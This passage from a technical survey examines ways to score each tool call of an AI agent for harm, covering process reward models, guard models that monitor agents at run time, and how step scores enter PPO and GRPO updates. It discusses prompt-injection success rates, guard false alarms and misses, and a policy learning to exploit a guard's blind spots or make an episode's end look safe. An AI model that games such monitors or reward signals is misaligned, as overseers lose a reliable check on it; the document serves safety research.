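In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) train a process reward model by temporal-difference learning on complete episodes, without replays. They argue that agents should be scored differently from mathematical reasoning because an agent's actions are rarely right or wrong in themselves. An agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can go back, and one that has to log in before posting a comment must first leave the page it wants. They therefore want a score that covers both "promise", the probability of eventual success after an action, and "progress",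 the change in that probability.

Write $M_t$ for the model's score after the agent's action at turn $t$, an estimate of $Q(s_t, a_t)$ for task success. The training program computes residuals along each episode, combines them into advantages $\hat A_t$ with GAE, and then sets a target for every turn:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma M_t - M_{t-1}, \qquad \hat Q_t = M_{t-1} + \hat A_t$$

At the last turn, the target is simply the outcome. The model then minimises the sum of a value loss and an advantage loss:

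$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(M_t - \hat Q_t\big)^2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\Big((M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat Q_t - \hat Q_{t-1})\Big)^2$$

Xi and colleagues set $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$ and sampled 16 episodes per task. They used three environments: WebShop (a simulated online shop, at most 6 turns), BabyAI (a grid world, at most 20 turns) and TextCraft (a crafting game, at most 20 turns). With this $\lambda$, the labels are mostly Monte Carlo in WebShop's short episodes, but in a 20-turn episode the final outcome's weight in the first turn's target falls to 0.38.

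The advantage loss is meant to capture progress, but the formulas imply something else. Without a discount, $\hat Q_{t-1} = M_{t-1} + \lambda \hat A_t$, and therefore

$$\hat Q_t - \hat Q_{t-1} = (1 - \lambda)\,\hat A_t$$

At $\lambda = 0.95$, the target for the change in score is only 5% of the estimated advantage. If the training code follows the published formulas, this loss mostly pulls neighbouring scores together. Xi and colleagues found that performance fell when they removed the loss, so some smoothing may help on their tasks. But a harm score should sometimes jump. In the harmful database episode, the correct score rises by 0.8 at the migration, and the advantage loss would pull that rise towards 0.04.

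### What the AgentPRM scores improved

All of AgentPRM's results concern task success. Beam search keeps several partial episodes, samples several next actions for each, and continues with the highest-scoring ones. With eight partial episodes and eight actions each, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 76.0 on WebShop, compared with 54.5 when the scores guiding the search came from a model trained by copying the episode's outcome to every turn. On TextCraft the figures were 56.7 and 44.3, and on BabyAI 89.8 and 89.1. The two scoring models differ in both training targets and loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bootstrapping. With a half-billion-parameter model, the same search scored 32.9 on TextCraft, no better than fine-tuning the agent on its own successful episodes.

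Xi and colleagues also compared their labels with those from 16 replays per turn. In best-of-64, the agent completes 64 episodes and the program picks the one whose final turn scores highest.

| Task | Tokens for replay labels, relative to TD labels | Best-of-64: replay / TD | Beam search, 8×8: replay / TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 1.9× | 72.0 / 74.0 | 70.5 / 76.0 |
| BabyAI | 2.8× | 93.1 / 94.4 | 88.3 / 89.8 |
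| GSM8K | 1.5× | 65.0 / 74.7 | 70.1 / 73.4 |

The replay labels followed the hard rule, so the table compares TD with the cruder kind of replay label. The WebShop and BabyAI tests had only 100 and 90 tasks, too few for differences of one or two points to be meaningful. TD's token saving is more reliable and should grow with episode length. Replaying 16 times from every turn uses about as many tokens as 8 full episodes per turn, while TD needs only 16 episodes in total. With 50 turns of equal length, replay labels would take about 25 times as many tokens.

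The reinforcement learning experiment is less informative about step scores than it appears. Xi and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model with PPO on BabyAI and TextCraft, and reported steadier and faster improvement than with other reward models. According to the paper's appendix, the reward for each episode was the process reward model's score at the final turn, so PPO received only one reward per episode. The process reward model's training target at that turn was the episode's outcome.

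A developer could adapt the method to harm by replacing the success outcome with the harm label, but the 16 episodes per task would then usually contain no harm. If one episode in 1,000 is harmful, all 16 are harmless for 98% of tasks, and every target for those tasks pushes the scores towards zero. Beam search is also a problem because the agent must act in eight copies of the environment to keep eight partial episodes going. In a live system, the search would try out the actions it was supposed to prevent, so a score could help only if a guard model computed it before each call ran.

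A harm scorer would also have to recognise danger in tools that its training episodes didn't include. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) notes that on ProcessBench, an earlier benchmark, trained process reward models did worse than prompted language models outside their training distribution.

### When the tool result is a matter of luck

AgentPRM measures progress as the difference between the scores of successive actions. Xi and colleagues justify this by assuming that the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always produces the same next state. The value of the new state then equals the score of the action that led to it:

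$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - Q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The second equality fails when the tool result contains new information. In the database example, the default connection has a score of 0.2 before the agent knows where it leads. The result then shows that it leads either to production, where the value is 0.6, or to a harmless database, where it is 0. The difference between successive scores assigns this jump to the agent's next action.

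| Action | Score of previous action | Score of this action | Difference | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the default connection | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Run the migration on production | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Stop to check on production | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Any action, default connection proved harmless | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

The migration receives a penalty of 0.8, twice what it should be, because 0.4 of the rise in risk came from the agent happening to connect to production. An agent that finds a harmless database gets credit for reducing the risk by 0.2, whatever it does next. An agent that finds production and stops gets the same credit, although its decision reduced the risk by 0.6.

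On average, this error doesn't bias a policy update, because it adds the same 0.4 to both options in front of production and leaves the gap between running the migration and stopping at 1. But it makes each score noisier, and it matters a lot if a developer uses the scores to find the worst steps in a log or to block every action above some threshold.

The error also loses most of the information in near misses when the default connection is rarely production. If it is production only one time in 300, its score is 0.002. Running the migration on production then gets a penalty of 0.998 and stopping gets a credit of only 0.002, when the correct values are still 0.4 and 0.6. Nearly all the signal comes from the few episodes that ended in harm, and episodes in which the agent stopped at the critical moment look like ordinary ones.

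The remedy is to score each turn twice, before and after the agent writes its next call, which a cost value head can do. For turn 4, the first score is 0.6 and the second is 1, so the difference is the correct 0.4.

### Smoothing a reward model that already has step labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, use temporal differences for a different purpose, to make neighbouring scores consistent. They start from mathematical solutions in which every step already has a correctness label, and train a process reward model on n-step TD targets. Each target adds the rewards of the next few steps to the model's own prediction after them. Their code limits each target to the range from 0 to 1 and trains with cross-entropy.

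The bootstrapped part of the target has less influence than the method's name suggests. A correct step earns a reward of at least 1 and the target is capped at 1, so a correct step followed by other correct ones has a target of exactly 1, whatever the model predicts for later steps. *TDRM* therefore offers little evidence on whether TD can spread a single end label over many turns, which is the problem a harm scorer faces.

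The resulting scores are smoother, with an average TD error between steps of 0.174, compared with 0.281 for a model trained directly on the step labels. This is expected, since the model was trained to reduce that error. The gains in choosing answers were modest. On 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, picking the best of 1,024 answers gave 58.4% accuracy, against 56.2% for the directly trained model. When both reward models were based on Llama 3.1 8B instead of a Qwen model, the smoothed scores did slightly worse with 128 answers (43.2% against 44.4%) and slightly better with 1,024 (45.6% against 44.8%).

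Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward that combined a check of the final answer with the process reward model's score, which had a weight of 0.2. As in the AgentPRM experiment, each answer received a single score, here from its second-to-last step, and GRPO spread the combined reward equally over all tokens. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 11.0% before training, 23.3% after training on the answer check alone and 23.8% after training on the combination. Training on the process reward model alone reduced accuracy to 8.3%. The learned score was useful as a small addition to a reliable outcome check, but a developer training against harm often has no check as reliable as a known correct answer.

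Smoothness is also a questionable goal for harm scores. The correct cost values in the harmful database episode are flat at first and then make two large jumps. Zhang and colleagues found that their method substantially lowered the scores of the steps that the ordinary model rated highest. A harm scorer that behaved the same way would understate the risk of the most dangerous steps.

### Tree search with a safety rating

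*STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels steps for harm. It trains chat models to reason about a request before answering, and its steps are passages of reasoning, not tool calls. The labels come from Monte Carlo tree search, a kind of replay that explores promising branches more.

The search builds a tree for each prompt, with a partial chain of reasoning at each node. In each round, the program walks down the tree, at each level choosing the branch with the highest value of

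$$v_i + 1.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_i}{n_i}}$$

where $v_i$ is the branch's average reward so far, $n_i$ is the number of visits to it and $N_i$ is the number of visits to its parent. The second term favours branches that the program has rarely tried. The model then proposes four possible next steps and completes an answer from one of them. The program makes 200 such rounds per prompt.

The same model rates each finished answer for helpfulness $H$ and safety $S$, both scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The reward is

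$$R = S \cdot H + 2S = S\,(H + 2)$$

Since $H + 2$ is always positive, the reward has the same sign as the safety rating, and every safe answer scores higher than every unsafe one. A plain refusal with $S = 1$ and $H = -1$ earns 1. A detailed answer to a dangerous request, with $S = -1$ and $H = 1$, earns −3, and a less helpful unsafe answer would be penalized less. The program passes the reward back to every step on the path that led to the answer. A reasoning step whose three completions earn 3, 1 and −3 has a value of about 0.33, their average, which estimates how safely answers tend to end from there.

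These values differ from a cost value because the search returns more often to branches that did well. The average therefore reflects a model that can retry and choose among branches, and it will tend to understate how often the model would cause harm without the search.

To train the model, Zhang and colleagues paired steps that followed the same partial reasoning but had clearly different values. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred output of each pair more likely, and repeated the search and training three times. They tested the models on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, using two methods of disguising the requests. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the model gave less harmful help. Averaged over the two methods, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.38 to 0.85 for Qwen2 7B. The Llama model also won 38.7%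 of comparisons with GPT-4 on general helpfulness, up from 25.6%.

Much of that gain came before any step labels were used. Llama already scored 0.65 after the initial fine-tuning on reasoning examples written by GPT-4o. An ablation tested the effect of the steps more directly by comparing one round of DPO on step pairs with one round on pairs of complete answers, using the same search trees and the same number of training examples. Llama scored 0.70 with step pairs and 0.67 with complete answers, so the step labels helped, but by much less than the overall gain.

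Zhang and colleagues also trained a process reward model on 70,000 pairs from the trees. They used it to choose among answers at inference time, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. Choosing answers this way added about 0.06 to the StrongReject score.

For tool-using agents, the most useful part of the design may be comparing steps with the same history. Two actions taken after reaching the same production database follow the same random tool results, so the error those results cause cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference between the scores is $1 - 0 = 1$, which matches the difference between the true advantages, $0.4 - (-0.6)$. The pairs for the process reward model don't have this property, because they only need to come from the same depth of the same tree. In an agent's tree, such a pair could compare a branch that reached production with one that happened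 to find a test copy.

A tree search over tool calls would also need a resettable environment for each branch. In *STAIR*, an unsafe line of reasoning does no harm until it becomes an answer, and the program can discard it. An agent's search would delete a database table in some branches, and the agent could learn from those branches only if the table was in a copy of the database.

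## Models that judge each tool call directly

Replay labels and temporal-difference targets both start from how episodes ended, so an agent has to do harm before a model can learn from it. A guard model instead reads the task, the history and one proposed tool call, and classifies the call as safe or unsafe, usually before the call runs. Several guard models published in 2026 do this at every turn. Their outputs could be used as step scores, but they classify a single call, whereas a cost value estimates the expected cost over the rest of the episode.

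### An unsafe call or a risky position

A guard judges whether a call is unsafe given what came before it, whereas a cost value estimates how likely harm is from that point on, given how the agent behaves.

At turn 3 of the database example, the agent opens the default connection. A sensible judge passes this call because connecting to a database changes nothing in it, but the cost value doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. When the result shows that the connection is to the production database, the cost value rises to 0.6, although the agent still hasn't proposed a call that a judge would have reason to flag.

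Suppose training makes the agent more careful, so it runs the unchecked migration on production with probability 0.06 instead of 0.6. Every forecast made before the migration falls by a factor of ten, but the judge's labels stay the same.

| Event | Judge's label | Forecast after the event, original agent | Forecast after the event, careful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the README | safe | 0.1 | 0.01 |
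| Chooses the default connection | safe | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Result shows production | no call to judge | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Runs the migration unchecked | unsafe | 1 | 1 |
| Stops to check instead | safe | 0 | 0 |

This stability is useful in training, because running an unchecked migration on production is unsafe whichever agent proposes it. A judge can also learn from unsafe calls that researchers collected or generated elsewhere, which makes up for the shortage of harmful episodes.

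A judge gives no signal at turn 3, where the true cost advantage is 0.1, but at turn 4 it does as well as a perfect cost value. The average label at turn 4 is 0.6, so the migration scores 0.4 above average and stopping scores 0.6 below, which are the true advantages. The judge does well there because the harm immediately follows the call it flags. Harm can also build up over calls that all look routine. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. A judge that reads the history can flag the link, but has little basis for flagging the earlier calls.

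### Labelling one call at a time

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) built TS-Bench, a set of labelled tool calls, and TS-Guard, a guard trained on it. They took tasks from four existing safety datasets, let language models act on them, and labelled each tool call as safe (0), controversial (0.5) or unsafe (1). They also labelled whether the user's request was harmful and whether the call is linked to a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in the agent's input, for example in a tool result.

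TS-Guard, a 7-billion-parameter model, writes a short analysis and then answers all three questions. Mou and colleagues trained it with GRPO on 2,193 calls. Each correct answer earned a third of a point, so a guard that rated the call correctly but misread the request and missed the attack would earn one third. Rewarding all three answers gave higher F1 scores (which reflect both missed unsafe calls and false alarms) and fewer false alarms than rewarding the safety rating alone.

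The two extra questions also show that TS-Bench leaves out careless mistakes by the agent. Its unsafe calls are caused by either a malicious user or a prompt injection. In the database accident, a well-meaning developer made a reasonable request and nobody attacked the agent. Training agents to avoid such mistakes would require a different kind of label.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates its examples with a program called StepGen, which plans a task with one designated first unsafe action. A language model simulates the tools. StepGen then keeps the history up to that action and writes two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses the risky action and one in which it notices the risk and finishes the task another way. A fourth episode uses the same tools for a harmless purpose, so the guard doesn't learn to treat a tool's name as evidence of danger. Adding these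 harmless episodes raised the F1 score on one set of TS-Bench calls from 69.2 to 75.2.

StepGuard has 4 billion parameters. Zheng and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 3,000 examples, after which it classified 91.1% of unsafe examples correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. They then used a version of GRPO that gives more weight to whichever class the guard currently gets wrong more often. If $\Delta$ is the accuracy on safe examples minus the accuracy on unsafe ones, measured against a target gap, the weights are

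$$\omega_{\text{safe}} = 1 + \eta \max(-\Delta, 0), \qquad \omega_{\text{unsafe}} = 1 + \eta \max(\Delta, 0)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. A second factor corrects for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. Ordinary GRPO narrowed the gap between the classes from 21.8 to 13.0 points, and the weighted version narrowed it to 8.0, with 78.4% accuracy on safe examples and 86.4% on unsafe ones.

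Zheng and colleagues also tested how well such training generalizes to new risks. The guard correctly classified 74.9% of episodes from six sources of risk after fine-tuning on only the other two, close to the 76.8% it reached after training on all eight. Before fine-tuning, it classified 49.6% correctly.

### Labels that look ahead

Three other projects add information about the rest of the episode to the label. Lin and colleagues first mark the earliest hazardous step in each episode. A language model proposes the labels and two people review them independently. Their guard, DreamGuard, then learns two scores. The immediate-hazard score is a judgement of the current call. The prefix-risk score has a target of 1 at the hazardous step $t^*$. The step just before it also gets 1, and the target shrinks at earlier steps:

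$$y_t = e^{-(t^* - t - 1)/\rho} \quad \text{for } 1 \le t^* - t \le K$$

The target is 0 in harmless episodes and at steps more than $K$ turns before the hazard. In the harmful database episode, with $t^* = 4$ and $\rho = 2$, the targets are 0.37 for listing the files, 0.61 for reading the README, and 1 for choosing the default connection. One in five episodes with that connection ends in harm, so the target for choosing it averages 0.2 over many episodes, which equals the cost value. The prefix-risk score is therefore a discounted cost value learned by Monte Carlo. It forecasts harm for the agents that produced the training episodes, and the forecast will be off for an agent that behaves differently.

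DreamGuard keeps a fixed-size summary of the episode rather than rereading the history at each call. A frozen language model turns each new piece of text into a vector, and a small recurrent network uses it to update the summary. From the summary, the network predicts the state after the proposed call and scores it. In an ablation on ASSE-Security, a benchmark of security risks, removing the immediate-hazard score cut F1 from 82.9 to 52.1. Removing the prefix-risk score cut F1 only to 80.9, but raised false alarms on safe episodes from 9.8% to 24.9%.

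*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) labels when a monitor should act. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, marks three points in each unsafe episode: the first step where the risk is visible, the step that breaks the rules, and the last step where stopping still prevents the harm. The monitor can let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it, and its reward depends on the stage of the episode.

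| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible risk yet | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, no violation yet | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Violation, with time left to prevent harm | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| After the violation, with time left to prevent harm | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last step at which harm is preventable | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In the database example, all three points would probably fall on the migration at turn 4. The last row then applies, so asking the developer "this is production, shall I go ahead?" earns the same −1 as letting the migration run. Asking would have been a good response here, so anyone reusing the schedule would want to change that row.

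The training compares each response only with others sampled after the same history, and gives safe steps and intervention steps equal total weight. When Gu and colleagues varied only this part of the training, their method scored 41.2 on Youden's index, which is the percentage of unsafe episodes caught plus the percentage of safe episodes left alone, minus 100. GRPO with one reward per episode scored 39.6, and a version with per-step rewards normalised over the whole task scored 34.8. Step-level rewards can therefore do worse than a single reward per episode if the training compares largely unrelated steps.

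In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) train a guard that first summarises what it expects to happen, then gives a verdict based on the history and that summary. They simulated episodes with language models playing both the agent and its tools, cut them at key decision points, and had GPT-5.5 label 75,180 partial episodes as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe. The risks include mistakes by a well-meaning agent, such as acting on a wrong assumption. During training, half of the reward for a summary depends on how well it matches the real continuation, and half on whether verdicts based on it are correct.

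The forecast appears to help. Across three benchmarks, attacks succeeded 7.2% of the time with the full method, 14.8% when Xiong and colleagues left forecasting out of the training, and 5.2% when they gave the guard a summary of the true future. The guard does worse when it sees little of the episode, and 28.0% of attacks succeeded when only the first quarter was visible. As with DreamGuard, the true continuations come from other agents (simulated ones here), so the forecast isn't about the policy a developer would be training.

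### How accurate the guards are

The five projects measure success differently, and only the results for TS-Guard and StepGuard in the table below count individual calls.

| Guard | Training data | Training method | Benchmark | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 2,193 labelled calls | GRPO, three-part reward | TS-Bench, 7,188 calls | Accuracy per call: 84.8% (AgentHarm), 95.0% (ASB), 91.7% (AgentDojo) |
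| StepGuard | Simulated episodes with matched branches | Fine-tuning, then class-weighted GRPO | Two parts of TS-Bench | Accuracy per call: 73.8% (AgentHarm), 95.7% (AgentDojo) |
| DreamGuard | SafetyDrift episodes with step labels | Recurrent model with two risk scores | SafetyDrift and three others | F1 per episode: 96.4 (SafetyDrift), 74.9 to 82.9 (others) |
| StepSafe, 4B | Recorded and generated episodes with three marked points | Fine-tuning, stage-based GRPO, self-distillation | Five benchmarks, 4,033 episodes | Accuracy per episode: 76.5% |
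| JANUS | 75,180 partial episodes | GRPO on forecast and verdict together | Four benchmarks | Attack success: 7.1%, against 39.7% without a guard |

The per-call figures depend heavily on how controversial calls, the middle category, are counted. The table counts them as unsafe for TS-Guard. If they count as safe, TS-Guard's accuracy on AgentHarm, a set of malicious requests, drops to 64.8%, below the 71.3% that a guard would score by calling everything safe. Zheng and colleagues retested TS-Guard and got the same 91.7% on AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection and has no controversial calls, but 76.2% on AgentHarm, where 43% of calls are controversial. The two papers probably count controversial calls differently.

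Guards also rank differently on different benchmarks, which averages obscure. In Zheng and colleagues' AgentHarm test, Llama Guard 3, an ordinary content filter, beat both specialised guards with 82.2%, because a harmful request is visible in the text. On AgentDojo, its F1 score was only 26.1, compared with StepGuard's 93.0.

DreamGuard's result on SafetyDrift also needs some caution because its training data came from the same benchmark. Every guard's false-alarm rate there is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests a very small test set. With the same thresholds, DreamGuard's false-alarm rate was 3.7% on SafetyDrift and 29.4% on AgentDojo.

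Researchers also disagree about when a guard should intervene. Lin and colleagues treat early intervention as a success, and report that DreamGuard acts an average of 3.63 steps before the hazard on SafetyDrift. Gu and colleagues treat an intervention two or more steps ahead as premature. They report that the 4-billion-parameter StepSafe first acted at the last preventable step in 29.7% of unsafe episodes, one step before it in 29.4%, earlier still in 19.5%, and too late or never in 21.3%. Their view suits a training reward better, because a guard that objected to listing the files, three steps before the migration, would teach the agent nothing about databases.

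### From run-time guard to training reward

All five projects built their models mainly to watch an agent at run time and block calls, pause the task or send the agent feedback. Mou and colleagues name training the agent and guard separately as a limitation, and suggest training them jointly. To use a guard's verdict as a training reward, developers would have to change the guard's output, its speed and how they measure its errors.

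Most guards choose from two or three labels, so if an agent samples eight calls at the same point and the guard passes all of them, the safety reward can't rank them. TS-Guard's middle rating, "controversial", adds some gradation, but not reliably. On AgentDojo, the guard rated 52.8% of the unsafe calls unsafe and another 36.7% controversial. If the three ratings were scored 0, 0.5 and 1, more than a third of the unsafe calls would get only half the penalty.

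A developer could instead use the probability that the guard assigns to the word "unsafe". But Mou and colleagues found that their training mainly reduced the model's uncertainty at the final verdict, so this probability will often be close to 0 or 1 whether or not the verdict is right. DreamGuard produces continuous scores. Its developers set the thresholds by taking the highest score in each safe episode and choosing a cut-off that only a chosen share of those scores exceeds. That controls the number of false alarms, but it doesn't make a score of 0.6 mean a 60% risk, which matters if a training program subtracts one score from another.

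A reward also leaves out the guard's explanation. In a test with indirect prompt injections, 86.5% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. This fell to 26.0% when the agent saw only TS-Guard's safety rating and to 7.0% when it saw the full analysis. The test gave the agent feedback during episodes and did not train it, but the results suggest that using the rating alone loses some of the guard's usefulness.

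A training batch of 256 episodes with 50 turns each contains 12,800 tool calls. TS-Guard takes 1.36 seconds per call and writes about 200 tokens for each verdict, so scoring the batch one call at a time would take 4.8 hours. DreamGuard averages 25 milliseconds per call and would take about five minutes, though the two timings come from different test set-ups. AGrail, a guard that uses GPT-4o to run its own checks, takes 8.75 seconds per call, or 31 hours per batch.

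In deployment, the agent has to wait for each verdict, but a training program can score all the calls together after the episodes end and spread the work over many processors. Long histories are harder to handle. Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, and a 50-turn episode with long tool results would be many times longer. DreamGuard avoids this problem by using a fixed-size summary, but the summary may lose a detail such as the name of a database.

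In TS-Bench's test set, 47% of the calls are unsafe or controversial. If the agent being trained is reasonably well behaved, the share in its own episodes might be one in 1,000, and a much larger share of alarms would then be false. In Zheng and colleagues' retest, TS-Guard classified 94.4% of safe examples and 74.7% of unsafe ones correctly. At those rates, 1,000 calls with one unsafe call among them would produce, on average, about 56 false alarms and 0.75 correct ones, or one correct alarm in 76. If the errors were independent, 94% of harmless 50-turn episodes would contain at least one false alarm.

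Random false alarms would average out over many episodes, like other noise in the update, but systematic ones would not. If a guard flags most calls that touch a database, the reward will teach the agent to avoid databases, even in tasks that need them. Zheng and colleagues also found that a guard's verdicts were less stable on the kind of call it judges less well. TS-Guard's verdicts flipped on 8.6% of unsafe examples and 0.7% of safe ones.

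A developer can measure false alarms with little reviewing, since nearly all the policy's calls are safe. A random sample of 1,000 calls would produce fewer than 60 alarms to read. Missed unsafe calls are much harder to find, because the same sample would contain only one unsafe call on average. StepGen suggests a test in which the developer takes real histories from the current policy, replaces the next call with one known to be unsafe, and counts how many the guard catches. The artificial calls may be easier to spot than the agent's own mistakes, so the test probably overestimates how many of those mistakes the guard would catch. The developer would also have to repeat both measurements during training, because the agent's behaviour changes and a policy that trains on the guard's verdicts may learn to exploit its misses.

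### Scoring calls for correctness

Researchers have also built process reward models for tool calls, but these rate whether a call is right for the task. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests such models on 984 pairs of calls. Each pair has one correct call and one plausible but wrong call, both following the same history. Some wrong calls come from a model that chose a different action from the reference solution. Others come from complete failed episodes, in which a language model located the first mistake and wrote a correction. Three language models then checked the pairs, and their decisions agreed with human judgement 96% of the time in a sample of 100.

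Process reward models built for mathematics or web navigation scored between 49.2% and 52.8%, about the 50% expected from random choice, so what they had learned about steps didn't carry over to tool calls. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 scored 75.1% and 74.4%. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 78.6% after Li and colleagues trained it on such pairs with GRPO, but only 57.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. On kinds of task that the training data didn't cover, the GRPO-trained model improved and the fine-tuned one got worse.

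The part of the benchmark drawn from BFCL, an existing test of tool use, looks doubtful. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below chance on those calls, at 44.1% and 45.9%, although both had helped to check the pairs. Some of the labels may be wrong, or the question may be unclear.

Li and colleagues also used the scorers to pick the best of eight attempts at a task. Scorers with higher accuracy on the benchmark gave larger gains, and those below 50% often gave worse results than using no scorer.

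None of this measures safety. A typical wrong call in the benchmark copies a file without first changing to the right folder, which fails but harms nobody. In the database example, correctness and safety scores could even conflict. The developer asked for a tidier database, so a reference solution would probably contain the migration, and stopping to check would count as a plausible but wrong alternative. A scorer trained on such pairs would prefer the call that drops the table.

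## How a step score enters the policy update

To update the policy from a scorer's ratings of each turn, the developer must decide which tokens receive a score, whether to use the score itself or its change since the previous turn, how widely to assign blame for an unsafe turn, and how much weight to give safety relative to the task. A poor choice on any of these can keep most of what the scorer learned from reaching the policy.

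### Which token carries the score

A policy update changes the probabilities of tokens. In each turn, the model writes the reasoning and the tool call, and the environment supplies the tool result. Updating the probabilities of the result tokens would train the agent to predict tool output, such as log files, so the training program masks those tokens, which means leaving them out of the objective. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), for example, averages its objective over only the tokens the model generates.

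A step score naturally goes on the closing token of the tool call, since the call isn't complete before then. Every other token of the turn gets a score of zero. A score on the first token of the tool result would be lost because that position is masked in the update.

GAE passes the penalty back from the closing token to earlier tokens, but with a per-token $\lambda$ of 0.95, almost none of it reaches a token 100 positions earlier. If the agent settled on a dangerous plan in its first sentence of reasoning, that sentence gets almost no direct penalty. For it to be penalized much, the critic's predicted cost would have to rise there in response to the plan. A simpler solution is to compute one advantage per turn and assign it to every token the model generated in that turn.

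GAE shouldn't count the masked tokens as steps either. Otherwise, a 2,000-token log between two calls would keep a penalty on the later call from reaching the earlier one.

### Danger or change in danger

A cost value head predicts the probability of harm after each turn. The developer can penalize that probability or only its change from the previous turn. In the harmful database episode, the probabilities after the five turns are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 1 and 1, which add up to 2.8. The changes are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0, which add up to 0.9.

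Raw danger penalizes the agent again for every turn it spends in a risky position. Suppose the agent finds it has reached production, spends ten turns on read-only checks, and then asks the developer what to do. The ten turns at a danger of 0.6 add 6.0, so this careful episode has a total penalty of 6.8, while the episode that destroyed the table has 2.8. Training on these totals would teach the agent to finish the migration quickly instead of checking and asking. Under the other rule, the ten turns add nothing and the careful episode totals $-0.1$.

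The changes behave well because they cancel in pairs. If $\hat V_t$ is the predicted danger before turn $t$, and the last change runs to the actual harm label $h$, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(\hat V_{t+1} - \hat V_t\big) + \big(h - \hat V_T\big) = h - \hat V_1$$

The changes in the score over an episode add up to the harm label minus the scorer's first prediction, which the agent's actions in that episode can't affect. Scoring errors in the middle of the episode therefore change how much penalty each turn gets, but not how episodes rank by total penalty. This fails if the last change is measured to the scorer's final prediction instead of the harm label, because the agent could then lower its total by making the end of an episode look safe.

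Guard models rate each call separately, so their verdicts should be summed without taking differences. In the harmful episode, the verdicts are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0, which add up to the correct total of 1. Taking differences would penalize the migration at turn 4 and then cancel that penalty at turn 5.

Scoring each turn both before and after the agent writes its call removes the effect of chance in the tool result. A near miss, in which the agent finds production and stops, then totals $0.1 - 0.6 = -0.5$. The totals no longer match the harm label in each episode, but if the scores are correct, they match it on average, apart from the same constant.

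### Adding the scores up again

PPO with GAE can keep a penalty near the turn that earned it. A penalty $p$ at turn $k$ adds

$$(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,p \ \text{ for } t \le k, \qquad 0 \ \text{ for } t > k$$

to the blame for turn $t$, so later turns get none and earlier turns get less the further back they are. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ per turn, a penalty of 0.4 for the migration adds 0.2 to turn 3, 0.1 to turn 2 and 0.05 to turn 1. At $\lambda = 1$ all the earlier turns get the full 0.4, so a dense reward doesn't guarantee local blame even in PPO.

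Standard GRPO adds up an episode's rewards, $R_i = \sum_t r_{i,t}$, and gives every turn the same advantage based on that total, which removes all information about which turn earned which score. If each turn's score is the change in predicted danger, the scores add up to the episode's harm label minus the starting prediction. Every episode in the group starts from the same prompt, so the starting prediction is the same for all of them, and subtracting the group mean cancels it. The advantage is then the harm label minus the group's average harm label, which is exactly what GRPO would have used without a scorer.

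Raw danger scores change the GRPO update, but mostly for the worse. In a large group of database episodes, the average total is 0.5. The harmful episode gets a blame of 2.3 at every turn. A near miss with a total of 0.8 gets a blame of 0.3, even though the agent did the right thing in the end. Removing the luck helps by raising the near miss's credit from 0.1 to 0.5, but GRPO still gives the same credit to the careless connection and the decision to stop.

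| Turn of the harmful episode | GRPO, end label | GRPO, sum of changes | GRPO, sum of raw danger | PPO, GAE with $\lambda = 0.5$ | Each turn's own change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists the files | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 2. Reads the README | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 3. Connects to production | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| 4. Runs the migration | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
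| 5. Reports | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |

The table assumes correct predictions and leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

*ProAS* (2026) derives the same result from the gradient. When the policy being updated is still the one that generated the data, the clipping in the objective has no effect, and each step's gradient is scaled by the advantage of the whole episode.

Some projects normalise rewards over turns, which sounds like a solution but isn't one if they copy the episode's reward to each turn first. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* gives the formula. With $S_i$ turns in episode $i$ and $M$ turns in the whole group, the mean becomes

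$$\mu_{\text{turn}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i S_i R_i$$

Longer episodes now weigh more in the baseline, but all turns in an episode still share one advantage. If the harmful run has five turns and nine harmless runs have three each, the mean cost rises from 0.1 to $5/32 \approx 0.16$, and the cost advantage of every turn in the harmful run falls from 0.9 to 0.84.

### One advantage per turn

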